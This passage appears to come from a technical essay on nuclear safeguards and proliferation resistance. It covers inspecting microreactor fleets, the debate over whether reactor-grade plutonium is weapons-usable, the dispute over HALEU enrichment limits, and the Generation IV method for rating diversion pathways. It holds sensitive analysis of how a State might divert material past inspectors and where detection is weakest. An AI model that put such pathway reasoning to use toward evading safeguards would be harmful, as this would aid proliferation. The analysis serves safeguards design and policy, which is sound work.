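A floating plant can be moved with its whole reactor on board. Russia has operated the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a barge with two reactors, at the Arctic port of Pevek since 2020, where it remains under the authority of a nuclear-weapon State. If Russia moored a similar plant in the harbour of a State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, its nuclear material would come under safeguards even if Russia still owned the vessel. Inspectors would ideally verify the fuel at the shipyard, and would also need to know if the barge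 left its mooring.

### Microreactors and the number of inspectors

Microreactors produce at most a few tens of megawatts, often much less, and companies hope to install them at mines, military bases and remote towns. Inspectors may find it simple to verify one microreactor, but a hundred could take more of their time than the rest of a country's nuclear industry.

Suppose a State has 100 microreactors of 5 MWe each at separate sites, which together produce half as much electricity as one large reactor. To meet the three-month goal by inspection alone, the IAEA would need to make one annual inventory check and three interim visits at each site, or 400 visits a year. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025. If each visit took two inspectors five days, including travel, the fleet would require 4,000 inspector-days a year, or 40 inspectors each spending 100 days in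 the field.

The sites may also contain more uranium-235 than their power output suggests. A core with 500 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains about 99 kg of uranium-235, well over a significant quantity. The same mass of uranium enriched to 4.5%, which is typical of a large reactor, would contain only 22.5 kg.

The IAEA could save effort by visiting a random sample of sites. If inspectors chose 20 of the 100 sites each year and a State diverted a whole core from one of them, they would have a 20% chance of visiting that site. If the cores were smaller and the State needed cores from three sites to obtain a significant quantity, the chance of visiting at least one of the three would rise to 49%. Smaller cores therefore make random inspection more effective, although a designer is unlikely to choose the core size for that reason.

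Instruments would have to cover the other sites. Fission of about 1 g of material produces one megawatt-day of heat, so a thermal power monitor gives a good estimate of how much fuel the reactor has consumed. The monitor has to account for every use of the energy. If a plant supplies both electricity and district heating and only the generator is metered, inspectors could not tell a change in heating demand from a change in reactor operation.

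Remote monitoring also needs a reliable and secure data link, and Whitlock and colleagues note that some of the places being considered for remote reactors may not have one. Instruments could store their data on site until the next visit, but the IAEA might then learn of a broken seal months late. Compact buildings can also make repairs difficult, because they leave little space around the equipment and expose technicians to more radiation.

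Whitlock and colleagues suggest that if more developers ask the IAEA for advice, its design staff may have to treat related designs as a group, such as all microreactors with graphite fuel blocks, and give priority to those closest to construction.

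## Technical and institutional barriers, and the dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Many companies and laboratories, like the designers of China's pebble bed reactor, call their reactors and fuel cycles proliferation-resistant, meaning that they are poor sources of weapons material. Whether this is true depends on who wants the material and how much time they have.

### The 2002 definition

Proliferation resistance is the degree to which a nuclear energy system impedes a State from diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing technology to acquire nuclear explosives. Specialists at an IAEA meeting agreed on this definition in October 2002, and the agency published it that December in a report known as STR-332. The definition is still in use, for example in Scherer's *Application of INPRO Methodology to FRs and AFCs*, a paper on fast reactors, but it does not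 cover theft by groups acting without the State. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) treats such theft separately, as a matter of physical protection.

STR-332 distinguishes intrinsic features, which come from the technical design, from extrinsic measures, which come from States' decisions and commitments. Fuel too radioactive to handle is an intrinsic feature. Treaties, export conditions, multinational ownership of a plant and IAEA inspection are extrinsic measures.

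The definition of intrinsic features also includes those that make extrinsic measures easier to apply. A drain tank of accurately known volume in a molten salt reactor therefore counts, although it does not make the salt less useful for weapons. Zentner, in *Nuclear Proliferation*, thinks designing for verification is more productive than looking for a technology that nobody can misuse. He also distinguishes proliferation resistance from proliferation risk, which depends on whether a State wants weapons. The National Academies' *Glossary and Acronyms* warns that people often misread "proliferation resistant" as "proliferation proof".

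### Which barriers stop whom

The US Energy Department set up a task force in 1999 to look for technical ways of making civilian nuclear power more proliferation-resistant. Its members ranged from a manager at the French reprocessing company COGEMA to Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The task force published its findings through the department's Nuclear Energy Research Advisory Committee (NERAC) as *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2000). The table gives some of the report's ratings of how much each barrier matters against different adversaries.

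| Barrier | Advanced State, openly | Advanced State, secretly | Less advanced State, secretly | Group without a State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic mix | moderate | low | moderate to high | high |
| Chemical form | very low | very low | moderate to high | high |
| Radiation | very low | low | moderate | high |
| Mass and bulk | very low | low | low | moderate |
| Facility hard to misuse | moderate | moderate | high | very low |
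| Time needed | very low | very low | moderate | high |

These are the members' judgements, not measurements, but most of the barriers matter much more against a thief than against an advanced State.

Radiation from an unshielded spent fuel assembly can give a person nearby a fatal dose, so a thief would need a heavy cask and a way to load it. The State's own operator already has the casks, the cranes and staff who move such fuel routinely. To extract the plutonium, a State also needs shielded rooms with remote handling equipment, which an advanced State either has or can build.

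This barrier also fades, because after the first decade or so most of the penetrating radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. Only a tenth of the caesium remains after a century. The IAEA's security recommendations therefore let a State protect some kinds of irradiated fuel at one category lower than before irradiation only while the dose rate exceeds 1 gray per hour at a distance of one metre.

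**Chemical form.** Nuclear material in a fuel cycle is usually an oxide, a solution or a gas, and a State would have to convert it to metal for a weapon. The IAEA's glossary estimates how long this would take if the State had already built and tested the necessary plants. The estimate is one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and for unirradiated mixtures such as MOX, although mixtures tend towards the longer end. It is one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

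On these figures, mixing plutonium with uranium delays a prepared State by at most about two weeks. This matters for recycling schemes that never separate pure plutonium, such as pyroprocessing. The Science Council's *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium* defends an American recycling plan from 2006 by arguing that its mixed product would be useless for weapons without further processing. That may be true, but the further processing would be much harder for a thief than for a State.

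Dilution makes plutonium harder for a thief to carry. A thief could carry 8 kg of plutonium by hand as pure oxide, but the same amount is spread through about 114 kg of heavy metal in fresh MOX fuel containing 7% plutonium, and through 800 kg or more in spent fuel. A State has lifting equipment, so the extra weight hardly hinders it, though it must move more items past the IAEA's cameras.

Diluting one isotope with another is much more effective, because chemical processes cannot separate them. Ordinary power reactor fuel is under 5% uranium-235, so anyone who wanted weapons material from it would need an enrichment plant. This dilution is probably the strongest intrinsic barrier in today's fuel cycle, although it gives little protection against a State that already has centrifuges.

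**Difficulty of misuse.** A reactor is harder to misuse if it is built without channels that could hold undeclared targets. The entry in the last column is "very low" because a thief does not intend to run the reactor. Against a State, the barrier lasts until engineers can modify the plant, and they can work openly once the State has expelled inspectors. The task force therefore wanted research into enrichment processes that nobody could practicably adapt to reach weapons levels. Zentner adds that even a plant that is hard to misuse teaches its owner skills that could be useful in another plant that inspectors do not know about.

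A thief has to get through all of these barriers quickly, with limited equipment, while the authorities are searching. A State can prepare for years and controls the police. A barrier that adds two months of chemistry may therefore stop a thief altogether, while a State may simply plan for the extra time.

### Credit for barriers

Two months can still be useful if inspectors detect the diversion at the start. Bragin, Carlson and Leslie, of Australia's safeguards office, argue in *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that technical barriers can at least slow a State that breaks out of the non-proliferation regime, which strengthens deterrence. They want such barriers to reinforce institutions, not replace them.

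The NERAC task force went a little further, expecting better intrinsic barriers to make inspections less intensive and less costly. It also pointed out that these barriers can outlast political arrangements. The properties of spent fuel do not depend on whether a government stays in a treaty, gives inspectors access or pays its guards. Zentner, however, warns against using a claim of proliferation resistance as a reason to relax safeguards or export controls.

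The IAEA already gives some credit for technical barriers. Spent fuel is radioactive and its plutonium must be chemically separated, so the IAEA sets a longer timeliness goal for that plutonium than for separated plutonium and can check it less often. It still applies safeguards to spent fuel, and it uses the same significant quantity for both.

Rating the proliferation resistance of a whole system is harder. A French industry group devised a method called SAPRA, in which experts score each barrier and add up the scores. In the total, a strong barrier at one plant can offset a weak one at another, even though a State could choose the weaker plant. According to Zentner, a study of a proposed South Korean fuel cycle found that many barriers do not guarantee robust resistance. The Generation IV Forum instead traces the routes a State might take. The IAEA's *Technical Features to Enhance Proliferation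 Resistance of Nuclear Energy Systems* (2010) surveys the intrinsic features of new systems without ranking them.

### What makes plutonium reactor-grade

Uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes. The US government classifies plutonium by its plutonium-240 content: below 7% is weapons-grade, 7% to 19% is fuel-grade, and anything higher is reactor-grade. Typical compositions, rounded, are as follows.

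| Isotope | Weapons-grade | Reactor-grade | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-238 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 88 years |
| Plutonium-239 | 94% | 60% | 24,100 years |
| Plutonium-240 | 6% | 24% | 6,560 years |
| Plutonium-241 | 0.4% | 9% | 14 years |
| Plutonium-242 | under 0.1% | 5% | 375,000 years |

Plutonium-240 often fissions spontaneously, releasing neutrons that can start the chain reaction in a weapon too early and make the explosion smaller and less predictable. Plutonium-238 produces about 0.57 watts of heat per gram, which would amount to about 59 watts in 8 kg of the reactor-grade mixture, compared with half a watt in the weapons-grade mixture. Plutonium-241 decays to americium-241, whose gamma rays increase the dose to anyone handling the material.

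Some of these difficulties fade with time. More than half of the plutonium-238 decays within a century. Plutonium-240 also decays faster than plutonium-239, so the mixture slowly becomes more suitable for weapons. After 10,000 years, the plutonium-240 content in the table would fall from 24% to about 14%, which is fuel-grade. A repository such as Onkalo therefore cannot rely on the isotopic barrier for the whole time it has to hold the plutonium.

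### The case that it is usable

J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1973, made the best-known argument that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. In *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (Mark, 1993), a revision of his 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, he concluded that a terrorist group or a State near the threshold of making weapons could use plutonium from light water reactors to cause significant damage. In his view, a straightforward design would not be appreciably more difficult with this material than with weapons-grade plutonium.

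Much of the dispute is about what happens if the chain reaction starts too early. Mark held that even the smallest resulting explosion would be very destructive. CCNR (2024), a paper from a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, quotes his estimate that severe damage would extend a third to half of a mile, compared with about a mile for the weapons used against Japan.

The US government took the same position in the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), part of a study of what to do with surplus weapons plutonium. The department stated that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient and efficient. It held that both unsophisticated proliferators and advanced nuclear-weapon States could use reactor-grade plutonium, and that the main drawback was that such weapons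 would be more complicated to design, make and handle.

In 1962 the United States tested a nuclear device in Nevada using British-supplied plutonium that it described as reactor-grade. It disclosed the test in 1977, the year President Carter's administration turned against commercial reprocessing, and said in 1994 that the yield had been below 20 kilotons. It has not published the plutonium's isotopic composition.

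That omission weakens the test as evidence. In 1962, before they introduced the fuel-grade category, American officials used only two grades, so "reactor-grade" could mean anything above 7% plutonium-240. Outside estimates of the material used range from only somewhat worse than weapons-grade to what would still count as reactor-grade today. The test shows that plutonium with more plutonium-240 than the weapons-grade limit can explode, but not how a device would perform with plutonium from a modern power reactor.

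### The contrary case

Bruno Pellaud, a Swiss physicist who headed the IAEA's safeguards department in the 1990s, argued in 2002 that plutonium from light water reactors is not easily used in weapons, and that it is practically unusable for them after being recycled as MOX fuel. He proposed dividing plutonium into several categories by isotopic mix and concentrating controls on the most dangerous. Plutonium with more than 30% plutonium-240, typical of spent MOX fuel, would be in the least dangerous category.

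Günther Kessler, a reactor physicist at Karlsruhe, relied on heat instead. He and his colleagues calculated that plutonium containing several per cent plutonium-238 would make the temperatures inside a weapon unmanageable, though the exact limit depended on how advanced the weapon was. They suggested adapting the fuel cycle so that its plutonium always exceeded that limit. Ordinary reactor-grade plutonium usually contains only 1% to 3% plutonium-238, so this is mainly a proposal for future fuel.

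Other critics dispute how people have used Mark's work. DeVolpi, in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, accuses some non-proliferation advocates of quoting him selectively to support exaggerated warnings. George Stanford, writing for the Science Council, calls the fear of reactor-grade plutonium "overblown" and traces it partly to Mark's paper and the 1962 test. These critics can also point out that no State is known to have built its arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium. The nuclear-weapon States made plutonium specifically for weapons, usually in special reactors from which they removed the fuel early.

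A State's preference for better material does not show what it would do if it could not get any. According to the foreword to *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018), a State that wants weapons and already has reactor-grade plutonium may see its options differently from one that can choose its material. Building a production reactor takes years and may be detected, while a store of separated plutonium is available at once.

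A text from the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) says that heat and radiation might require weapon makers to use more shielding and take greater precautions, but calls the difficulties "not prohibitive". It concludes that a simple design would be assured of a yield of one to a few kilotons. The UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* reports wide agreement that a State with sophisticated weapons expertise could, within reason, overcome poor isotopic quality. It adds that the detailed assessments are too sensitive to discuss openly.

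Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important evidence. The governments that hold it have reprocessing policies to defend, and some critics want plutonium recycling to succeed. Still, the conclusion of Mark and the US officials on whether an explosion is possible deserves more weight than Kessler's, because they had access to weapons data and he had to work from open sources. Pellaud's point that a military would prefer better plutonium is compatible with their conclusion.

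The UK laboratory also regards the isotopic mix as largely irrelevant to theft, because a group's use of stolen plutonium in a low-yield device, or even its mere possession of the material, would already be unacceptable. The NERAC task force rated the isotopic barrier "high" against such groups. It was considering how hard the material is to use, whereas the laboratory was considering what a government could tolerate. The laboratory's approach is more sensible for deciding how many guards a plutonium store needs.

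### The 80% rule

The IAEA treats nearly all plutonium alike. Only plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, which space agencies use in spacecraft power supplies, can be exempted from safeguards because of its isotopic mix. The plutonium-238 in 8 kg of this material would produce more than 3.6 kilowatts of heat, over sixty times as much as the plutonium-238 in 8 kg of the reactor-grade mixture.

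Power reactor plutonium does not come close to this limit, so the IAEA safeguards Rokkasho's product as strictly as weapons-grade plutonium. Under a scheme like Pellaud's, inspectors might check some plutonium less often, but they would first have to verify the isotopic mix of each batch. They would also have to make sure that nobody had swapped it for material better suited to weapons.

### Attractiveness scales

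Charles Bathke and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to replace the argument over grades with a numerical score. *Material Attractiveness and Why It Is Important* (Bathke, 2014) describes this "figure of merit", which compares nuclear materials by their critical mass as bare metal, heat output and radiation dose rate. An increase in any of the three lowers the score. The scale is logarithmic, and materials that score above 1 count as potentially usable in a weapon.

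A second version includes the rate of spontaneous neutron emission. It is meant for a less advanced State that wants a reliably high yield, and reactor-grade plutonium scores much lower on it. The two versions reproduce the disagreement between Mark and his critics. The neutrons matter a great deal to such a State, but they make little difference to an advanced State or to an adversary who would be satisfied with any nuclear explosion.

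*The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, a paper from the same programme, applies the method to the products of several kinds of reprocessing. It finds no fuel cycle that would justify relaxing international safeguards or national physical protection. Mixing plutonium with other elements from spent fuel may lower its score, but not by enough to justify leaving it unprotected.

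The Los Alamos team chose the constants so that uranium enriched to 20%, and plutonium with 80% plutonium-238, would fall on the boundary at 1. The scale is useful for comparing materials, but it therefore cannot provide independent support for either limit. There has since been a separate dispute over the 20% limit.

### HALEU

The IAEA's significant quantity and timeliness goal for uranium both change abruptly at 20% uranium-235. A significant quantity is about 380 kg of uranium in fuel enriched to 19.75% but 125 kg in fuel enriched to 20%, even though the two fuels are almost identical.

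For decades this mattered little, because civilian users needed only small amounts of uranium near the limit, mostly for research reactors. Many advanced reactors would use far more. Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues (2024), including Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first American hydrogen bomb, argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20%, so some HALEU could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. They proposed a civilian limit of 10% or 12%.

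A 10% enrichment limit would have a precedent in security recommendations. The IAEA's physical protection recommendations already place uranium containing 10 kg or more of uranium-235 in a higher category if it is enriched to between 10% and 20% than if it is enriched to less than 10%. Safeguards rules do not separate these two enrichment ranges.

Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the article by Kemp and colleagues unconvincing. They want a limit set by weighing a technology's benefits against its proliferation risks, and they say Kemp and colleagues almost completely dismissed the cost of lowering enrichment. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body with more than 10,000 members, also disputed the article in its *Open letter to Science* (2024), though it accepted that the risks need continual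 evaluation.

The limits would affect some designs much more than others. China's HTR-PM, with fuel enriched to 8.5%, could meet either limit, but the Xe-100, with fuel enriched to 15.5%, could not meet even the higher one. A microreactor core with 500 kg of uranium at 19.75% would need about 820 kg at 12% to hold the same amount of uranium-235. The designer would have to make the core larger or refuel it more often, and more frequent refuelling gives a State more opportunities to divert fuel.

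Kemp and colleagues replied to the society in November 2024, by which time both sides had recommended that NNSA evaluate the risk. On 2 January 2025 its administrator, Jill Hruby, announced that the agency was finalising plans to commission a National Academies report, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). (Frank von Hippel, one of the *Science* authors, co-founded IPFM.) Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as the factors that matter, which suggests that a single enrichment limit for every reactor may not be the best rule. She left office later in January, when the administration changed.

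## How the Generation IV Forum evaluates proliferation resistance and physical protection

The Generation IV International Forum, through which several governments cooperate on six types of advanced reactor, tries to evaluate whole plants, whereas enrichment limits and plutonium grades describe only the material. In 2002 it adopted the goal that its systems should be "a very unattractive and the least desirable route" to weapons-usable material, and set up a working group to develop a way of evaluating designs against that goal.

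The group published its method in 2006 and released Revision 6 in September 2011. Revision 6 was still current in 2022, according to *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers* by Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues. The working group's later summary, *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PR&PP) Evaluation Methodology* by van der Ende, Cipiti and colleagues, cites work from 2023 and still relies on Revision 6.

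An evaluation has three stages. Analysts define the challenges a plant may face, work out how the plant and its safeguards would respond, and present the outcomes. Safety engineers reason in a similar way when they trace a fault through a plant to its consequences. The Generation IV International Forum recommends doing the evaluation and the safety analysis in parallel because they need similar information about the design.

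### Challenges

The analysts first identify the adversary. For proliferation resistance, this is the host State, which they assume to be a non-nuclear-weapon State under IAEA safeguards. The State can secretly divert declared material or misuse a declared plant. It can also do either openly, which is called breakout, or build a secret plant, perhaps by copying equipment from the declared one.

For physical protection, the adversaries are outsiders, insiders, or both working together. They may want to steal material for a nuclear explosive or a dirty bomb, steal technical information, or sabotage the plant.

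The analysts must also specify what the adversary can do. A State's capabilities include its technical skills, money, industry, uranium resources and existing nuclear plants. These may change when it acquires the plant under evaluation. For instance, a country with no reprocessing experience gains some when it buys a recycling plant. The analysts must therefore say whether they are judging the State's capabilities before or after it acquires the plant.

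The method's results describe how a plant would respond if a particular State or group attempted any of this, not how likely an attempt is.

### Elements, targets and pathways

The working group tested its method on a hypothetical plant, the Example Sodium Fast Reactor. The site has four sodium-cooled reactors of 350 MWe each, a store for spent fuel from light water reactors, and a facility that recycles fuel by pyroprocessing, which separates spent fuel electrochemically in molten salt. After two smaller trials, the group carried out a full study in 2007 and 2008 and issued the final report in October 2009.

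Analysts divide a nuclear site into elements, which may be whole buildings or single processes. In each element they look for targets, which for a State are material it could divert, equipment it could misuse, and technology it could copy. Material targets are the easiest to identify, because even an early design has a diagram showing how material flows through the site. The list of targets has to include waste that contains very little plutonium, since a State could hide extra plutonium there. Misuse is harder to analyse because it usually requires using several pieces of equipment together.

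A pathway is the sequence of actions that leads from a target to the adversary's objective. For a State, the stages are acquiring the material, processing it into a usable form and making a weapon, although the example study left out the last one. The analysts split each pathway into segments to assess how difficult each action is and whether inspectors would notice it.

The Generation IV International Forum's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) describes how four subgroups divided the work. The diversion subgroup chose five targets and developed ten pathways. The misuse subgroup identified six targets but analysed only one kind of misuse in detail. Van der Ende and colleagues report that analysts can readily find all the attractive targets if they make reasonable assumptions, but that listing every possible pathway is impractical. Analysts have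 to choose representative pathways and may miss the one a determined State would find.

### Nine measures

The analysts rate each of a State's pathways on six measures. Revision 6 suggests a metric for each measure, with five bands from very low to very high resistance. The table gives the lowest and highest bands.

| Measure | Suggested metric | Very low resistance | Very high resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
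| Technical difficulty | probability that the State fails for technical reasons | up to 5% | over 95% |
| Cost | yearly cost as a share of the military budget | up to 5% | over 100% |
| Time | time from the first action to material ready for a weapon | up to 3 months | over 30 years |
| Fissile material type | ranked categories of material | high-enriched uranium | low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | probability that safeguards detect the attempt | up to 5% | over 95% |
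| Detection resource efficiency | gigawatt-years of electrical capacity per inspector-day | under 0.01 | over 0.3 |

These metrics are only examples, and analysts may substitute others. Some of them have obvious weaknesses.

The material scale ranks weapons-grade plutonium as low resistance, reactor-grade as medium, and plutonium from fuel with a very high burnup as high. The forum explains that this order reflects what a State would prefer, and that even the plutonium ranked high is usable in a nuclear explosive. A reader who sees only the word "high" could easily conclude otherwise. HALEU is also hard to place on the scale, because the uranium categories are nominally 95% and 5% enriched and all the plutonium categories lie between them.

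Inspection efficiency can penalise a design for being small. The hypothetical fleet of 100 microreactors in the earlier section on hard-to-count fuel had a capacity of 0.5 GWe and needed 4,000 inspector-days a year:

0.5 GW-years ÷ 4,000 inspector-days = 0.000125 GW-years per inspector-day

This is one-eightieth of the upper limit of the worst band. The forum acknowledges a related problem with pebble bed reactors. A State needs to divert many pebbles, which makes diversion harder, but inspectors also have more items to account for, which lowers the rating.

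One of the three measures of physical protection is the probability of adversary success, which is the chance that attackers complete their pathway. Analysts estimate it mainly from whether guards could interrupt the attackers in time. In the example study, a probability above 80% counted as high and one below 10% as nil.

Consequences are the harm that follows if the attackers succeed. For theft, the study gave the highest rating to the loss of one significant quantity of material such as plutonium or high-enriched uranium. For sabotage, the forum suggests asking whether a radioactive release would stay inside the building, stay on the site or spread beyond it.

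The third measure, physical protection resources, covers the staff, equipment and money needed for protection. The study expressed it as a share of operating costs and rated anything above 10% as high. A designer can use the three measures together to compare ways of reducing risk, for example by asking whether a thicker wall would save enough on guards to cover its cost.

### Two ways out of the recycling plant

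In two of the pathways that the example study compares, the State diverts metal ingots containing uranium, plutonium and other heavy elements from the recycling plant. It hides the ingots either in a container for the metal parts of fuel assemblies or in one for recovered uranium, and the two types of container leave through different exits. In a third pathway, the State irradiates undeclared uranium in a reactor and extracts the plutonium at a secret plant.

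| Measure | Ingots leave with assembly parts | Ingots leave with recovered uranium | Undeclared uranium in a reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | low | low | medium |
| Cost | very low | very low | very low |
| Time | medium | medium | medium |
| Fissile material type | medium | medium | low |
| Detection probability | medium | high | low to high |
| Detection resource efficiency | high | high | low to high |

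The two diversion pathways differ only in detection probability, so a State that wanted to stay hidden would choose the exit for assembly parts, where detection is less likely. Designers can therefore concentrate on that exit, perhaps by adding a measurement there or changing the containers so that an ingot would be easy to notice.

The misuse pathway is harder to rank because it is more difficult than diversion but yields weapons-grade rather than reactor-grade plutonium. A State might choose diversion if it would accept a less predictable weapon, or misuse if it planned a reliable arsenal. The forum does not combine the six ratings into one score, because analysts would have to assume the State's preferences to weight them. Analysts discard a pathway only if another is at least as good for the State on every measure and better on at least one. The forum calls the remaining pathways the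 efficient frontier.

This avoids the weakness of SAPRA, the French scoring method described in the previous section. But it leaves the decision-maker to judge whether a harder pathway to plutonium better suited to weapons is a greater concern than an easier pathway to less suitable plutonium.

### Where detection happens

The detection rating for misuse, "low to high", is too broad to be of much use by itself. The study's ratings for the eleven steps of the pathway are more informative. Eight steps have a very low or low chance of detection. The chance is low to high for assembling fuel that contains the undeclared uranium, low to medium for cooling the irradiated fuel, and low to high for recovering the uranium afterwards.

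If detection at each step is independent, the chance of detecting the whole pathway is:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

Revision 6 gives typical values of 2% for very low, 10% for low, 50% for medium and 90% for high. The group suggested these values after the study, so they serve only as an illustration here. For the three important steps, the lower and upper ratings give:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

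1 − (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 99.5%

Adding the other eight steps at 2% each raises the lower figure only to about 38%. The safeguards designer should therefore concentrate on the three steps where a good instrument could make a large difference.

Assembly and recovery both take place at the recycling plant, so it is doubtful that the chances of detection at the two steps are independent. If one monitoring system covered both steps and the State found a way to deceive it, there would effectively be only one chance of detection between them. The lower figure for the three steps would then fall from 27% to 19%. Separate instruments for the two steps would make independence a more realistic assumption.

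The study also compared a reference core, which produces 0.73 kg of plutonium and other transuranic elements for every kilogram it consumes, with one variation that produces only 0.22 kg and needs fuel with a much higher concentration of these elements. Van der Ende and colleagues say the method could identify even small differences between designs in the misuse scenario. But all six overall ratings were the same for both cores. The bands are so wide that a designer would have to look at the individual steps, or at the underlying estimates, to see any effect of the change.

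### Breakout and armed attack

The study treated breakout as a change of strategy during diversion or misuse, rather than as a wholly separate threat. A State might break out immediately, work secretly and break out only if inspectors caught it, or work secretly until a planned breakout date. The subgroup rated five targets by proliferation time alone, since a State that has stopped hiding cares mainly about how soon it can get the material.

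Each strategy calls for different design features. Better cameras may deter a State that hopes to avoid detection, but they cannot delay one that has already expelled the inspectors. Against that State, the important features are how much material is on the site and how much processing it still needs.

In the physical protection study, the adversaries were twelve outsiders with military training and one insider. The group found that guards could prevent theft by stopping the attackers from leaving with the material, but could prevent sabotage only by keeping them away from the equipment. At the example site, the targets for theft and sabotage were so close together that guards probably could not tell in time which the attackers intended. They would therefore have to assume sabotage and deny access.

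The study concluded that the site needs reliable detection at its perimeter and that the designers should use barriers the plant needs anyway, such as the thick walls that shield workers from radiation. Safety systems that work without pumps or operators also help, because a saboteur has less to disable.

At an early stage nobody has designed the safeguards, so analysts have to assume what they will be. For the example site, the study's analysts assumed ten material balance areas and 27 measurement points. The Generation IV International Forum notes that such assumptions can become requirements for the real system. If a good rating depends on a neutron detector beside a particular exit, for instance, the designers know to leave room for one. *Implications for advanced safeguards derived from PR&PP case study results*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, builds on the study by considering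 what safeguards technology a combined reactor and recycling site would need.

### White papers on six reactors

The working group also applied its ideas to the forum's six reactor types, writing a white paper on each with the committee responsible for the design. It published the first set in 2011. The group and the committees began to update the papers in 2017, by which time small modular reactors had attracted much more interest. By 2022 they had published four of the updated papers, and they expected to release the other two, on molten salt and very-high-temperature reactors, by the end of that year.

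The supercritical water reactor is the closest of the six designs to today's light water reactors, according to Cipiti and colleagues. Its fuel comes in assemblies that are visible to cameras in any position, and the operator refuels it in batches, so inspectors could safeguard it in a similar way.

The three fast reactors, cooled by gas, lead or sodium, run on fuel rich in plutonium. According to the papers on the gas-cooled and lead-cooled types, recycling that keeps the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements is an advantage. As the previous section explained, this mixing mainly hinders thieves. The lead-cooled reactor's closed fuel cycle needs no enrichment, which removes one technology a State could misuse, but it does need a recycling plant, which a State could also misuse.

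For sodium-cooled reactors, the main concern is the blanket, a set of uranium assemblies that some designs place in or around the core to produce more plutonium. This plutonium is high quality but present in low concentrations. The white paper suggests adding other heavy elements to the blanket and relying on established safeguards to detect misuse. Inspectors could treat a small reactor with a sealed core as a single item.

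The very-high-temperature reactor uses graphite fuel blocks or pebbles. Inspectors can count blocks as they count ordinary fuel assemblies, but they cannot check spent blocks by their Cerenkov glow. Boyer and colleagues argue that inspectors should treat pebble fuel partly as bulk material, and the paper largely supports this view. It also predicts that the whole pebble-handling system will need containment and surveillance.

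Molten salt reactors that process their fuel on site have the strictest accounting requirements of the six reactor types. Designs without on-site removal of fission products need new salt only every four to eight years, which reduces the accounting work at the reactor. If another plant then processes the old salt, inspectors face the same measurement problems there.

A companion report, the Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), covers twelve subjects common to all the reactors, including microreactors and cyber threats. It advises designers to keep the fissile material in each assembly well below one significant quantity, so that a State or thief would have to take many assemblies to get that much.

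The working group's own example site does not follow this advice. A fresh assembly there contains about 16 kg of plutonium and other transuranic elements, and the study counted 8.78 kg of that mixture as one significant quantity:

16.1 kg ÷ 8.78 kg ≈ 1.8 significant quantities

A single missing assembly would therefore be enough to make up a significant quantity, whereas a light water reactor's spent assembly contains only about half of one. Smaller assemblies would help, but the operator would have to move more of them and inspectors would have more to count.

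The white papers are qualitative overviews that analyse pathways in less detail than the example study. The design committees helped to write them, and one stated aim was to highlight features that make each system unattractive for proliferation. They are useful as lists of problems for each reactor type but are too general to show which of the six is most resistant.

### Experts, States and secrets

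Most of the ratings depend on expert judgement, because there is no operating record from which to calculate how often a State's attempt to divert material from a fast reactor would fail, or how often inspectors would catch it. The Generation IV International Forum acknowledges the weaknesses of informal judgement, citing research in which experts underestimated uncertainty, misunderstood how far events depended on one another, and let their colleagues' beliefs influence them.

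It recommends a formal process in which the experts learn about these biases, answer carefully worded questions and record their reasons. Reviewers can then see where experts disagree and why. But the process cannot supply missing data, and the experts may agree on a number that nobody can test.

The results also depend on which State the analysts assume. The forum suggests assuming a military budget of about $2 billion a year for a State that has only reactors and $20 billion for one with a full fuel cycle. A secret programme costing $300 million a year would take 15% of the first budget but 1.5% of the second, so its cost would count as a low barrier in the first State and a very low barrier in the second, even though the plant is identical. A vendor that wants to sell the same reactor in several countries therefore needs more than one evaluation.

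Secrecy also limits the evaluations, because analysts who publish their work cannot use classified details of weapons and attacks, or the concealment strategies the IAEA assumes when it designs safeguards. They use broad categories instead, which the forum admits make the conclusions approximate.

In 2013 a US National Academies committee reviewed methods of this kind in *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*. It called them predefined frameworks, because they fix the factors to be assessed in advance, and was sceptical of their value to policy makers. The method leaves out the buyer's intentions, which a government needs to know about when deciding whether to export a reactor. An engineer can use the pathways to decide where to put a detector without knowing those intentions, so the criticism matters less to an engineer.

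The IAEA's International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles (INPRO) instead has assessors check a nuclear system against a list of requirements, using indicators with acceptance limits. For proliferation resistance, these cover subjects such as the State's treaty commitments, the attractiveness of the material and the difficulty of diverting it. In an IAEA study of fast reactors with closed fuel cycles, participants checked compliance with INPRO's criteria on proliferation resistance, economics, safety, the environment, waste and infrastructure. A country planning a nuclear programme may find such a list easier to use, because it covers everything the country has to consider. The Generation IV method is more useful for finding the weakest route through a particular plant.

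### Effects on real designs

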